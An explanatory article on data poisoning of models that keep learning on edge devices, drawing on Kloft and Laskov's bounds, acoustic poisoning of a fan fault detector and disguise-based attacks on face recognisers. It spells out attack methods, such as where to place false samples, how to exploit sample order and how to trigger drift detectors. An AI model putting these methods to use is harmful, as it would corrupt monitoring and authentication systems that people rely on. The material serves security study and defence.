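# Data poisoning of models that keep learning on edge devices

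## How does a small device keep learning, and where does poisoning come in?

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those numbers from examples. Engineers usually train a model once, in a data centre, on a fixed dataset they can inspect beforehand (batch training), and then install it on the device that will use it. Some edge devices, which sit near the source of the data and have limited memory and power, keep training the model after that. In online learning, a sensor board, gateway or phone repeatedly updates its model from what it has just measured, usually seeing each sample once or a few times. This lets the model follow changing conditions, but it also lets anyone who can influence the measurements influence the model. Doing so deliberately, by changing or adding training data, is called data poisoning.

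Many small devices could be poisoned through continued learning, but few could be today, because the usual practice is still to run a finished model without training it further. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of microcontrollers (single-chip computers of the kind inside sensors and appliances) at about 250 billion, and the number of machine-learning installations on such hardware at around 2 billion in 2022. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) found about 70 works on training models on such hardware, most of them from after 2023.

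### From a sensor reading to a changed weight

The raw output of a pressure sensor on a pipe, for example, shifts as the sensor ages. A small model on the sensor's board can convert each raw reading into a corrected pressure, and a reference instrument occasionally supplies the true value. Pavan and colleagues list a calibration system of this kind among the few systems that researchers have built for a real task where conditions keep changing.

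The device first reduces each new reading to a few informative numbers, though pressure readings need no reduction. For sound and images, a pre-trained network usually does this. Its weights stay frozen, so training data, poisoned or not, can alter only the small model that takes its output. An admission rule then determines whether the sample enters the cache, a small store of recent samples. When a trigger condition is met, the device trains on everything in the cache. The trigger is often a full cache, though some systems wait for accuracy to fall or for a statistical test to indicate that the data have changed. New samples then overwrite some or all of the cache. A cache can be as small as one sample, and often is in systems built for continuing change.

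The training itself is usually some form of stochastic gradient descent. Suppose the pressure model has a single weight w and multiplies the raw reading x by it. With y as the reference value, one update is:

new w = w − η × average over the cache of (w·x − y)·x

The bracket is the model's error on one sample. Multiplying the error by x gives the gradient, which is the slope of half the squared error as w changes. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

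Suppose the weight w is 1.00, the learning rate η is 0.1, and the ageing sensor reads low, so that the true pressure is 1.1 times the raw reading. The cache holds the (raw, true) pressure pairs (1, 1.1), (2, 2.2), (2, 2.2) and (3, 3.3). Their gradients are −0.1, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.9, which average −0.45, so the new weight is 1.045, almost halfway to the correct value of 1.1.

Suppose an attacker makes the reference instrument report 1.0 instead of 2.2 for one of the four samples. That sample's gradient becomes +2.0, the average becomes +0.15, and the weight moves in the wrong direction, to 0.985. The board then overwrites the cache, which erases the false value but leaves the weight shifted. Training on a second cache with the same four readings, all correct this time, raises the weight to 1.037, compared with 1.070 on a device that was never attacked. Clean data repair the damage here, and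 the learning rate determines how quickly. A network with thousands of weights and no reference instrument may not recover in the same way.

A cache is not enough for devices that have to add new skills without losing old ones. A network that trains only on new data tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is a replay memory, a store of selected older samples that the device keeps across updates and trains on again. Every system of this type in the survey by Pavan and colleagues has one. To save space, some systems compress the old samples, and one keeps synthetic samples instead.

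### Why train on the device at all

There would be little reason for a device to keep learning if its data never changed after deployment. Pavan and colleagues acknowledge that in a stable setting, collecting more labelled examples and retraining the model off the device would be more reliable.

But data do change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) treats each sample as a draw from a joint distribution of inputs and answers, and defines concept drift as a change in that distribution over time. In virtual drift, only the inputs change, as when the pump starts to run at higher pressures. In real drift, the relation between input and answer changes, as when the ageing sensor's raw "2" comes to mean 2.2 bar. Detecting real drift typically requires labelled data. Drift can happen suddenly, gradually while old and new conditions alternate, or through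 slow, continuous change. Old conditions can also return, as *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (2026) notes.

Motors wear out, often unpredictably, so a fault detector has to adapt to the wear. *Tin-Tin* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its motivating example. The problem is worse for wearable sensors. According to *BioTrain* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026), sweat, slipping electrodes and changing skin contact alter brain and eye signals from one session to the next.

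A device could still send its data to a server and receive a new model back, but this has drawbacks. Garai and Samui (2025), in *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, point out that detecting a smart speaker's wake word on a server would mean sending speech to the cloud continuously, which would reduce privacy and use more power. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning*, add delay as a drawback, which matters for drones and wearables. Local computation is not always the better choice, however, because it uses energy and memory, which Raghuwanshi and colleagues weigh against the energy, bandwidth and waiting time that transmission requires.

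### What fits on the device

Memory is the tightest limit. When running a model, a chip can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. Training has to keep them because the backward pass, which computes the gradients, needs them again. *TrainDeeploy* (2026) explains that the backward pass adds two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. Training also generally needs floating-point numbers, while running a model can often use small integers. The cache has to fit into the same memory. Pavan and colleagues found that it is often the largest item in the memory budget and that many papers leave it out of their figures.

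The microcontroller rows below come from their survey; most of the power values are estimates from manufacturers' datasheets. The phone row comes from *MobileFineTuner* (2025).

| Device | Working memory | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Processor inside a sensor package | 8 kB | about 1 mW |
| Basic microcontroller board (RP2040) | 264 kB | 20–50 mW |
| Microcontrollers with floating-point hardware | 60–512 kB | 20–600 mW |
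| Multi-core low-power boards (GAP9 and similar) | 15 kB–64 MB | 10–66 mW where measured |
| Phones in 2025 | 4–16 GB | 3,000–5,000 mAh battery |

Useful training can fit on the 264 kB board. Hu and colleagues used it to train a small network to reproduce the vibration of a healthy motor, so that a large reproduction error would signal a fault. They replaced most floating-point arithmetic with 8-bit integers, which saved up to 82% of the energy and 40% of the memory. The trained model's error was about twice as high on faulty bearings as on healthy ones. Each input was a window of 32 readings from a recording made at 12,000 readings per second, so a batch of 128 windows laid end to end covers about a third of a second.

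Wang and colleagues used a GAP9 board to train every layer of a small network for brain signals, with 7,900 weights, instead of only the last layer. They cut the memory needed for training from 5.4 MB to 0.67 MB and kept power under 50 mW. Accuracy rose by up to 35% over the unadapted model, though each dataset covered only five people. They estimate that a 320 mAh battery can power 211 training sessions, each of 40 passes over 200 samples.

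Phones can train much larger models. *MobileFineTuner* gives a rule of thumb that training at 16-bit precision takes 16 GB of memory per billion weights, so a language model with three billion weights would need 48 GB. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) reduces this by storing the original weights at 4 bits, freezing them, training only a small set of added weights, and recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (2025) aims to keep training on phones under 1 GB with similar methods.

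### What an attacker wants and knows

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as control over a subset of the training data, which the attacker gains by inserting or modifying samples. The poisoning rate is that subset's share of the whole. For fixed datasets, published rates can be tiny. *Poison in the Well* (2025) works with fewer than 25 samples out of 50,000, or 0.05%, and *SAGE* (2026) recounts a finding that someone buying expired web domains could have controlled 0.01% of a collection such as LAION-400M. On a stream, the rate depends on how many samples are counted, so a percentage means little without that number. The false reference value in the pressure example is 25% of its cache, but if the next 249 caches are clean, it is 0.1% of the thousand samples.

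Attackers have different goals. An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse in general. NIST cites an early attack on spam filters in which the training spam contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, which led the filter to block legitimate mail. A targeted attack aims to cause one chosen error, such as making a motor monitor miss one kind of fault, while everything else looks normal. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) observes that this is hard to notice because the system still works for most of its users. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned from poisoned data, that makes the model err only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker has to get the trigger into both the training data and a later input.

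These categories overlap in practice. Industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on operating data because normal signals drift. NIST describes how an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during that retraining, so that the detector later misses a real attack. NIST classifies this as general degradation, although the attacker's goal is to get a specific attack past the detector.

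Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's structure and its training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's outputs, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the structure but not the weights. Papers use these labels inconsistently: the "white-box" attacker in *Poison in the Well* knows only part of the training data, which makes the attack grey-box by NIST's definition. When data arrives in a stream, even an attacker who knows the model completely may not know what will arrive next. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies such an attacker, who can alter the current sample but knows neither the later samples nor the distribution they come from.

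Poisoning changes the model through its training data, while evasion feeds a misleading input to a model that stays fixed. Someone who jolts the pressure sensor may cause one wrong output, but if the weights have not changed, the model responds to the next untampered reading as it did before. Poisoning changes how the model responds to untampered readings too. On a device that keeps learning, one input can both evade and poison the model, because the model may make a prediction from a sample and then train on it.

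### How a stream differs from a fixed dataset

A fixed dataset can be cleaned before training, but a stream learner has to take samples as they arrive. According to *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, storing everything is not feasible, and a learner that falls behind must ignore new data or risk running out of memory. The model also keeps changing after deployment, so nobody can test its later versions in advance. Any check on incoming data has to run on the device's limited resources. In federated learning, where devices keep their data and send model updates to a server, privacy rules usually prevent any inspection of the data, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes.

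Trusted labels are also scarce. Pavan and colleagues found systems that ask the user for a handful of examples, small drones that take labels from their own flight controller, and anomaly detectors that use no labels at all. Wang and colleagues assume periodic calibration sessions with reference equipment. Between sessions, the device has no independent reference for checking its model.

The order of samples matters much more here than when a trainer shuffles a dataset and passes over it many times. Lourenço, Rodrigo and colleagues (2025), in *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams*, stress that nobody controls how the samples arrive. If the pressure model with a cache of one receives one honest sample (2, 2.2) and one false sample (2, 1.0), the weight ends at 0.92 when the false sample comes first and at 0.824 when it comes last. An attacker can exploit this. In the experiments of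 *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018), attacks that took the order of the data into account did significantly better than attacks that ignored it.

An attacker near a learning device may also be able to see how its outputs respond to one false sample before choosing the next, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset because the poison has to be ready before training starts. These differences alone do not establish how much this feedback helps the attacker, or whether a stream learner is easier to corrupt overall. Answering those questions requires bounds and measurements.

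By the time a problem is noticed, the poisoned samples may no longer exist. The owner of a fixed dataset can search it, remove suspect samples and train again. *Online data poisoning attack against edge AI paradigm for IoT-enabled smart city* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2023) considers edge devices on which new samples periodically overwrite the cache after training. This leaves only the current model and any saved earlier version. Restoring an earlier version, called a rollback, helps only if it was saved before the poisoning began.

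## Is a model that learns from a stream easier to poison than one trained once?

That depends mostly on how much of the incoming data the attacker supplies. An attacker who supplies all of it can push a stream learner as far as they like, but one who supplies 5% gains very little from the model's continued learning. The clearest evidence is for a very simple model, a detector that updates itself on whatever it accepts as normal. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved how far an attacker can shift such a detector and tested their predictions on recorded web traffic.

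### The best place for a false sample

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm at anything too different. The one that Kloft and Laskov studied treats each sample as a point, with one dimension for each number that describes the sample, and keeps the mean c of the normal points. It accepts a new point if it lies within a radius r of c, and otherwise raises an alarm. Engineers have used detectors of this kind on network traffic, wireless sensor networks and jet-engine vibrations.

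The detector starts with a mean computed from clean data and updates it using only the points it accepts. The radius stays fixed. Operators usually tune it by hand after looking at false alarms, and a radius that adjusted itself would give the attacker something else to poison.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular point, A, outside the sphere. A might be a malicious request to a web server or the vibration of a failing bearing in a motor. The attacker knows the current mean and can send new points, but cannot change the stored ones. If A lies 1.18 radii from the mean, the mean has to move 0.18 radii towards it. Kloft and Laskov measure the attack's progress as the shift D of the mean towards A, in radii.

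If a new point x has a weight of 1/n, the mean moves by (x − c)/n. Only movement towards A helps the attacker. With a as an arrow of length one pointing from the original mean to A, the useful part of the movement is (x − c)·a/n. An accepted point lies at most r from c, so the useful part is at most r/n, and it reaches r/n only at

x = c + r·a

The attacker's best false sample lies at the edge of the sphere, in the direction of A. Each update moves the sphere, so the attacker can place the next false sample slightly further out.

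For example, say normal readings average 0, the radius is 1, each new reading has a weight of one tenth, and the attacker wants the detector to accept a reading of 1.5. The attacker sends 1.0, which moves the mean to 0.1, and then 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The mean is now 0.5, so the detector accepts 1.5. At the start, it would have rejected four of those five false readings.

### Why forgetting helps the attacker

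A detector that keeps everything computes its mean from n clean points and all i false ones, so the latest false point has a weight of only 1/(n + i). The total shift is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Solving for i shows that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) false points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph first published this result in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give a new proof.

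A detector with a fixed window of n points gives each new point a weight of 1/n, however long it has been running. Under the simplest rule for making room in the window, every false point moves the mean by r/n, and

D = i/n

With n = 1,000, a shift of one radius takes about 1,718 false points if the detector keeps every point and 1,000 if it has a fixed window. A shift of three radii takes about 19,086 and 3,000 false points, respectively.

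Keeping every data point is still a weak defence. Kloft and Laskov point out that it defeats the purpose of online learning, because a detector that hardly responds to false points will also hardly respond to genuine change. Storage is not the obstacle, since a running mean needs only its current value and a count. A larger window slows the attack but slows adaptation in the same proportion.

A detector trained once can resist poisoning better than one that learns from a stream, if its owner filters the data first. Suppose the owner collects 1,000 genuine points and i false ones, discards any that lie outside the original clean sphere, and computes the mean once. Every remaining false point lies within one radius of the clean mean, so together they shift the mean by at most i/(1,000 + i) of a radius, which is always less than one radius. This limit holds because the sphere doesn't move. Without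 a filter, a single false point far enough away could shift the mean any distance, so training once on unfiltered data can be worse than learning from a filtered stream.

### Which stored point to discard

A detector with a fixed window needs a rule for what to discard when a new point arrives. Kloft and Laskov compare four options: the mean, a random point, the oldest point, and the point nearest to the new one.

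To discard the mean, the model subtracts one n-th of the current mean and adds one n-th of the new point. This rule gives a shift of exactly i/n. It also suits a small device because it requires storing only the mean, while the other three rules need every point in the window.

On average, a randomly chosen point equals the mean of the window, so the average shift is again i/n, although single runs vary.

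When the oldest point is removed, Kloft and Laskov argue informally that the result is much the same, since the attacker knows in advance which point will be removed. Working through the updates gives a faster attack. The first n points removed are genuine and lie on average at the original mean, not the current one. Replacing one of them with a false point at the edge of the shifted sphere moves the mean by (1 + D)/n radii instead of 1/n. The shift grows roughly as e^(i/n) − 1 until only false points remain in the window, and its rate later settles at about two radii per window of false points.

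Discarding the nearest point looks more promising, but an attacker can still move the mean by spreading out the false points. If they were all sent to the same part of the sphere's edge, they would mostly replace one another and the mean would hardly move. Each false sample replaces the stored point nearest to it. For each stored point, the attacker finds the most useful position in the region where that point is the nearest, then sends whichever of these samples moves the mean furthest towards A.

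Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on windows of 100 random points in 2 to 100 dimensions. Each attack used 500 false points, and they averaged ten runs. The shift grew linearly in every case. With few dimensions, the attack was about as slow as it was against a detector that keeps everything, but with many dimensions it was faster than against the rule that discards the mean.

They explain the effect of dimension with a rough calculation. If n equal regions fill a sphere of radius r in d dimensions, each region has a radius of about r × n^(−1/d). With 100 points, that is 0.1r in two dimensions and 0.95r in a hundred. In many dimensions, even the nearest stored point is far away, so replacing it moves the mean a long way. A device that learns from one or two numbers per sample would therefore get some protection from this rule. However, once the sphere has moved away from a stored point's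 region, no accepted sample can replace that point, and it permanently holds back the mean. That slows an attacker, but it would also slow the detector's response to genuine drift.

None of these rules prevents the linear attack, because under all of them a new point has as much weight after a year as on the first day. The table shows how many false points an attacker needs when n = 1,000. The rows for the detector trained once and for discarding the oldest point come from the calculations above, and the other rows come from Kloft and Laskov's formulas.

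| Detector | Shift of 0.18 radii | 1 radius | 3 radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once, behind a fixed filter | 220 | impossible | impossible |
| Keeps everything | 197 | 1,718 | 19,086 |
| Window, discards the mean | 180 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Window, discards the oldest point | 166 | 694 | about 1,670 |

The most distant exploit in Kloft and Laskov's web tests required a shift of about 0.18 radii. The type of memory makes little difference at that distance, but it matters for targets that look very different from normal data.

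### An attacker who supplies only part of the data

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. A deployed detector usually receives genuine data too, and this changes the result completely.

Let each new point be false with probability v and genuine otherwise. Genuine points still average out at the original mean, and for now the detector accepts all of them. Kloft and Laskov work this case out for the rule that discards the mean. A false point moves the mean forward by 1/n radii. A genuine point pulls it back by D/n on average, because the genuine data are centred D radii behind the shifted mean. The expected movement per new point is therefore

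(v − (1 − v)·D)/n

This is zero when D = v/(1 − v). The expected shift rises towards that value and never exceeds it:

expected D after i new points = v/(1 − v) × [1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i]

The window size n appears only in the square brackets, so it affects how quickly the shift approaches its limit but not the limit itself. An attacker with 5% of the data can expect a shift of at most 0.053 radii. With 10%, the limit is 0.11 radii, with 20% it is 0.25, and with half the data it is one full radius. For an attacker with 5%, the shift reaches 95% of its limit after about 3,150 new points if the window is 1,000, and after about 315 if it is 100.

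If the required shift is larger than the limit, waiting does not help the attacker. Kloft and Laskov consider this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one for a detector that keeps all its data, which an attacker can eventually defeat by sending enough false points.

In the same setting, an attacker who supplies a share v of a fixed dataset for batch training can shift the mean by at most v radii if the original clean sphere filters the data. The stream learner's limit is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − v), because its sphere moves and accepts false points from further out. With 5% of the data, an attacker can shift the stream learner's mean by up to 0.053 radii, compared with 0.050 for batch training. With 50%, the limits are 1 radius and 0.5, and with 90% they are 9 radii and 0.9.

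However, this limit applies to the average shift over many attacks. In a single attack, chance can move the mean further, especially if the window is small. For a long attack with 5% of the data and a window of 1,000, the standard deviation of the shift is at most 0.024 radii by Kloft and Laskov's variance bound. With a window of ten, the bound is 0.24 radii, more than four times the limit on the average shift. Most of this variation is ordinary noise in the genuine data, but attackers can wait until the noise moves the mean in the direction they want.

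Kloft and Laskov checked the formula in a simulation with two-dimensional data and 5% false points, and the shift followed the predicted curve closely over 500,000 new points. But their window held 100,000 points, which makes random variation tiny, so the simulation doesn't show how a detector with a very small window behaves.

### Stopping when false alarms rise

As an attack moves the sphere, some genuine points end up outside it, and a real detector would reject them. Those points then no longer pull the mean back, and false points make up a larger share of what the detector learns from. If the attacker moves the sphere far enough, the shift speeds up.

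Kloft and Laskov therefore add a stopping rule. The system monitors its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of genuine points that it rejects. If the rate exceeds a limit α, the system goes back to a safe earlier state and can switch learning off. With this rule, the expected shift never exceeds

(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

The bound comes from the same balance as before, with two corrections because up to a share α of the genuine points drops out. This loss can reduce the backward pull to as little as 1 − α times its earlier strength. The lost points also tend to lie on the side away from A, so the remaining points are centred slightly nearer to A, by at most α radii. If α is zero, the formula reduces to v/(1 − v).

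The limit on false alarms, α, has to be strict. For an attacker with 5% of the data, α = 0.5% raises the maximum expected shift from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, but α = 10% raises it to 0.17. The proof also assumes that genuine data are spread symmetrically around the original mean in the direction of A. Otherwise, the resets could themselves move the mean towards the target.

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires samples that are known to be genuine. Kloft and Laskov set aside 500 of them in their experiments. A rate of 0.5% means two or three false alarms in 500 samples, so a device that can store only a few dozen samples could not measure it reliably. For live systems, they suggest holding back new data, perhaps for a day, until there is enough to estimate the rate.

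### The tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute and used a random sample of 2,950 as normal data. For the attacks, they used 69 examples of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security. An exploit is an input that makes a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. The detector represented each request by its three-byte sequences, which gives nearly 17 million dimensions, although 250 directions accounted for 99% of the variation.

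In the first test, the attacker supplied all new data to a detector that stored 250 requests and discarded the one nearest to each new request. To get an exploit accepted, the attacker had to overwrite a number of points equal to 2% to 35% of the detector's starting set. The mean moved about half as fast as the formula i/n predicts, partly because the attacker had to build real requests, which can only approximate the ideal false points.

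For an attacker with a limited share of the traffic, they calculated how far each exploit lay outside the sphere around 1,000 normal requests. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii. Solving the limit for v gives the critical share that the attacker needs:

v = D/(1 + D)

The critical shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. Fifteen of the 20 exploits needed at least 13%, and the other five needed less than 10%. Kloft and Laskov summarise the range as 5 to 20%, which is wider than their own results.

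They then simulated attacks for the two extreme cases. For the most distant exploit, which targets the IIS 5.0 web server, theory predicted a critical share of 15.2%. The attack failed with 5%, 10% and 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. For the closest exploit, the predicted share was 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. Each simulation processed ten times as many points as the window held. The predicted curve is almost flat by then, so the failed attacks did not fail for lack of time.

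The agreement is close, but it covers only two exploits and traffic from one institute. The detector was also the one the theory describes, and the normal requests came from a fixed collection, so the detector had no continuing drift to follow.

The stopping rule worked under similar conditions. The detector normally rejected about 0.1% of genuine requests. Kloft and Laskov measured how much this rate rose when the attacker supplied different shares of the traffic, up to 25%, and concluded that a limit of 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation. The predicted critical shares were still accurate with that limit.

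### Where the bound stops applying

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows the detector's current mean. This is fairly realistic on a network, because an attacker who can observe the same traffic can calculate nearly the same mean. The assumption also makes the bound conservative, since an attacker who has to guess the mean can do no better than one who knows it.

More importantly, the limit assumes that the genuine data stay where they are, but devices are made to keep learning because their data are expected to drift. If the data drift 0.1 radii towards A, the same balance gives a limit of 0.1 + v/(1 − v), so the attacker has to cause less of the shift.

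The proof also assumes that false points arrive at random among the genuine ones, but an attacker could send them in a row. If 5% of a thousand samples are false, 50 consecutive false points would shift a detector with a window of 1,000 by 0.05 radii, and one with a window of ten by five radii. Genuine points would then lie outside the smaller-window detector's sphere, so it would reject them and could not recover without the stopping rule or some other kind of rollback.

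In Kloft and Laskov's detector, the radius limits the effect of each point. Many models have no such limit and can be much more sensitive. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on a detector that learns how traffic volumes on the links of a backbone network normally rise and fall together, and flags traffic that does not fit these patterns. For a week, the attacker added uneven extra traffic along one route. The detector learned to treat large swings on that route as normal, and was then more likely to miss a later flood of traffic there.

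Before the poisoning, the detector missed 4% of such floods. Adding 4% more traffic on the affected links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. In a slower version, the attacker increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks and had a 50% chance of going unnoticed. Comparing the two versions does not show how much repeated retraining helps the attacker, because the total added traffic also differs. The traffic percentages also do not correspond to v, since the attacker changed many measurements slightly instead of supplying a share of separate samples.

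Networks trained by gradient descent need a different analysis because one sample's effect on them depends on all the current weights. For models that learn a sequence of tasks, *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) classifies attacks by how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large the changes to the data are, and whether those changes shift the data's average or only increase its spread.

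For many edge devices, the limit on v is the hardest condition to meet. Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying 5 to 20% of the traffic to a busy website would be extremely expensive, because so many other people use it. But a pressure monitor may have only one sensor. An attacker who controls that sensor supplies all the data, so v is 100% and v/(1 − v) has no finite value. No new genuine readings pull the mean back or set off false alarms, and only genuine readings stored before the attack could reveal the shift. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes large poisoned shares as realistic because training data often come from sensors and industrial equipment that attackers can compromise.

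Using several sensors can restore the limit if each sends separate samples to the same model. If one of ten sensors is compromised and all report equally often, it supplies 10% of the samples (v = 10%), and the expected shift stays below 0.11 radii. But if the compromised sensor reports ten times as often as each of the others, it supplies 53% of the samples, and the limit rises to 1.1 radii.

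## What can an attacker put into a device's data, and by what route?

An attacker's route to a device's data determines how much of the data they control and what they can put into it. Someone holding a loudspeaker next to a sensor can affect every reading while the sound plays, but only in ways that sound can move the sensor. Someone who can write to the device's storage can insert any data they choose.

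| Route | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signal | A position close to the sensor | Readings, within the limits of what the sensor responds to |
| Ordinary use | A chance to use the device | Whole samples, but only ones the device accepts |
| Compromised or impersonated terminal | Control of a sensor or other unit that reports to the learning device, or of its cable or wireless link | Every reading from that unit |
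| Network traffic | The ability to send traffic through the monitored network | The added traffic, but nobody else's |
| Labels and user feedback | A user account, or control of the instrument that supplies the correct answers | The answers, often without touching the inputs |
| Stored samples | Write access to the cache, the replay memory or an archive of training records | Any stored input or label, without passing the admission rule |

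Kloft and Laskov's false web requests and Rubinstein and colleagues' uneven traffic both arrived over a network. In the pressure example, the attacker falsified the reference value, which served as the label.

The best-known attack on a deployed learning system came through user feedback. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post abuse. Some of those posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, so it is unclear how much of the abuse Tay had learned. Tay ran on servers, not on an edge device. The attacks described below were all experiments.

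### Using sound to hide a faulty fan

Many factory machines carry an accelerometer, a chip that measures vibration, so that a detector can raise an alarm when a part starts to fail. Sound of the right frequency can make some of these chips register vibration the machine is not producing. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) used such sound to poison a detector designed to train itself after installation.

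Because of an effect called aliasing, the false vibration can be much slower than the sound that causes it. Suppose a device reads its sensor 100 times a second and the sound wave repeats 1,003 times a second. Each reading comes 10.03 cycles after the last, so it falls 0.03 of a cycle further along the wave, and the readings trace out a wave that repeats 3 times a second. Ino and colleagues found that they could control the false vibration's frequency and strength by adjusting the sound's pitch and loudness.

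The detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The input was a spectrum of 800 numbers computed from eight seconds of vibration, and the middle layer had 10 units. A network that has learned healthy vibration reproduces it well but unfamiliar vibration badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the reproduction error exceeds a threshold.

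To make training cheap enough for a small device, the detector leaves the weights into the middle layer at their initial values and trains only the weights that lead out of it. Finding the best values is then a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the detector can update that solution one sample at a time:

new P = P − (P·hᵀ·h·P) / (1 + h·P·hᵀ)

new β = β + (new P)·hᵀ·(x − h·β)

Here x is the new input, h is the row of ten outputs that the middle layer produces for it, and β holds the trained weights. The last bracket is the error in reproducing x. P is a 10-by-10 matrix that summarises all earlier samples and determines how far a new one can move the weights. After each update the device can delete the sample, because P and β contain everything it needs for the next update.

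This update is somewhat resistant to poisoning. If the middle layer had a single unit that always output 1, P would be 1/n after n samples, and the second formula would become β + (x − β)/(n + 1), the running mean of a detector that keeps every sample. A network that has already learned from a lot of healthy vibration is therefore harder for poisoned samples to shift.

The attacker can get around this resistance by exploiting the system's drift detector. A machine may have several normal modes, such as slow and fast, and such a small network may not learn them all well, so the device can hold one network for each mode. The drift detector compares the running mean of the data that a network learned from with the running mean of the inputs that have arrived since. If the distance between the two exceeds a threshold, the device starts a new network and trains it on the new data. An attacker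 who triggers this gets a network that has learned no healthy vibration.

When the device later checks an input, it uses whichever network reproduces that input with the smallest error. It raises an alarm only if every network reproduces the input badly, so adding a network can prevent alarms but can't cause them.

Ino and colleagues glued two identical cooling fans together, attached a weight to a blade of one to imitate a fault, and mounted an accelerometer on top. They started the detector's training phase with only the healthy fan running, and the first network learned its vibration. Then they played the sound while the healthy fan kept running. The drift detector reacted, and a second network learned the false vibration.

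After training with the sound, the detector correctly classed the healthy fan as normal, but it also classed the unbalanced fan as normal because the second network reproduced its vibration well. The same detector had raised an alarm for the unbalanced fan when it trained without the sound. In an earlier experiment, the same team had poisoned a detector with only one network, so an attacker can exploit the drift detector but doesn't need it.

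The demonstration covered one fault on one type of sensor. Ino and colleagues set the alarm threshold by hand and reported no success rate. Small controller boards collected the readings, but a PC computed the spectra and ran the detector, so the experiment did not test the attack on a device that trains its own model.

The attacker also needs to know what the fault will look like in the vibration data, and has to be near the machine during the training phase, because the networks stop learning when it ends. Ino and colleagues poisoned the detector with audible sound. They argue that ultrasound would hide the attack from people nearby, but it affected the sensor less strongly and they did not use it to poison the detector. They also assume that nobody checks on the training. An owner who did might become suspicious, because the detector had built two networks for a fan with one normal mode.

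### Leading a face recogniser towards another person

An attacker who can pick up someone's phone may be able to poison its face recogniser without interfering with the sensor. A face recogniser stores a template, a set of measurements computed from photos of the phone's owner. Because faces look different with age, beards and lighting, some recognisers add new samples to the template whenever they accept a face. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) showed how an attacker could exploit these updates to make the recogniser accept the attacker's face as well as the owner's.

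The recogniser uses a pre-trained network to turn each photo into a list of numbers (512 for one of the networks tested). Photos of the same person produce similar lists. In the simplest version, the recogniser accepts a photo if its numbers are close enough to the average of the template, then adds the photo to the template. This is the same method as Kloft and Laskov's detector, and the attacker's own face corresponds to the point A outside the sphere.

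However, every sample has to come from a photo of a face, so the attacker can't simply send the best false sample. Lovisotto and colleagues solved this with coloured glasses. Their program chooses the colours of the frame so that the network's output for the attacker's face moves towards its output for the victim's face. A strong disguise gets the first photo accepted. As the template shifts, the attacker can use weaker disguises, and the accepted photos can be closer to the attacker's real face. Lovisotto and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the recogniser accepted at least half of the attacker's photos without glasses.

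In the main tests, the attacker knew the network and the rules for accepting and storing photos. They had one photo of the victim but did not know which photos were in the template. The attacker first practised on photos of other people to judge how strong the disguise had to be. The recogniser then accepted 79% to 83% of the disguised photos, depending on the network.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims drawn from 400 people, with ten photos in each victim's original template. The table gives the success rates for FaceNet, one of the three networks. Rejected photos count as attempts.

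| How the recogniser judges a new photo | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the average of the template | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| Same, with recent photos counting more | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| Distance to the nearest stored photo | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| Same, with recent photos counting more | 86% | 97% | 97% |

Geometry explains the large difference between the first and third rows. If the recogniser looks only at the nearest stored photo, a false photo at the edge of the accepted region extends that region by up to a full radius. If it uses the average of a ten-photo template instead, the same photo moves that average by at most one eleventh of a radius.

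According to the formula for a detector that keeps everything, ten perfectly placed photos could move that average by 0.67 radii. If the template had started with 100 photos, the same ten could move it by only 0.09 radii. A larger template should therefore slow the attack considerably, but it should also slow genuine updates.

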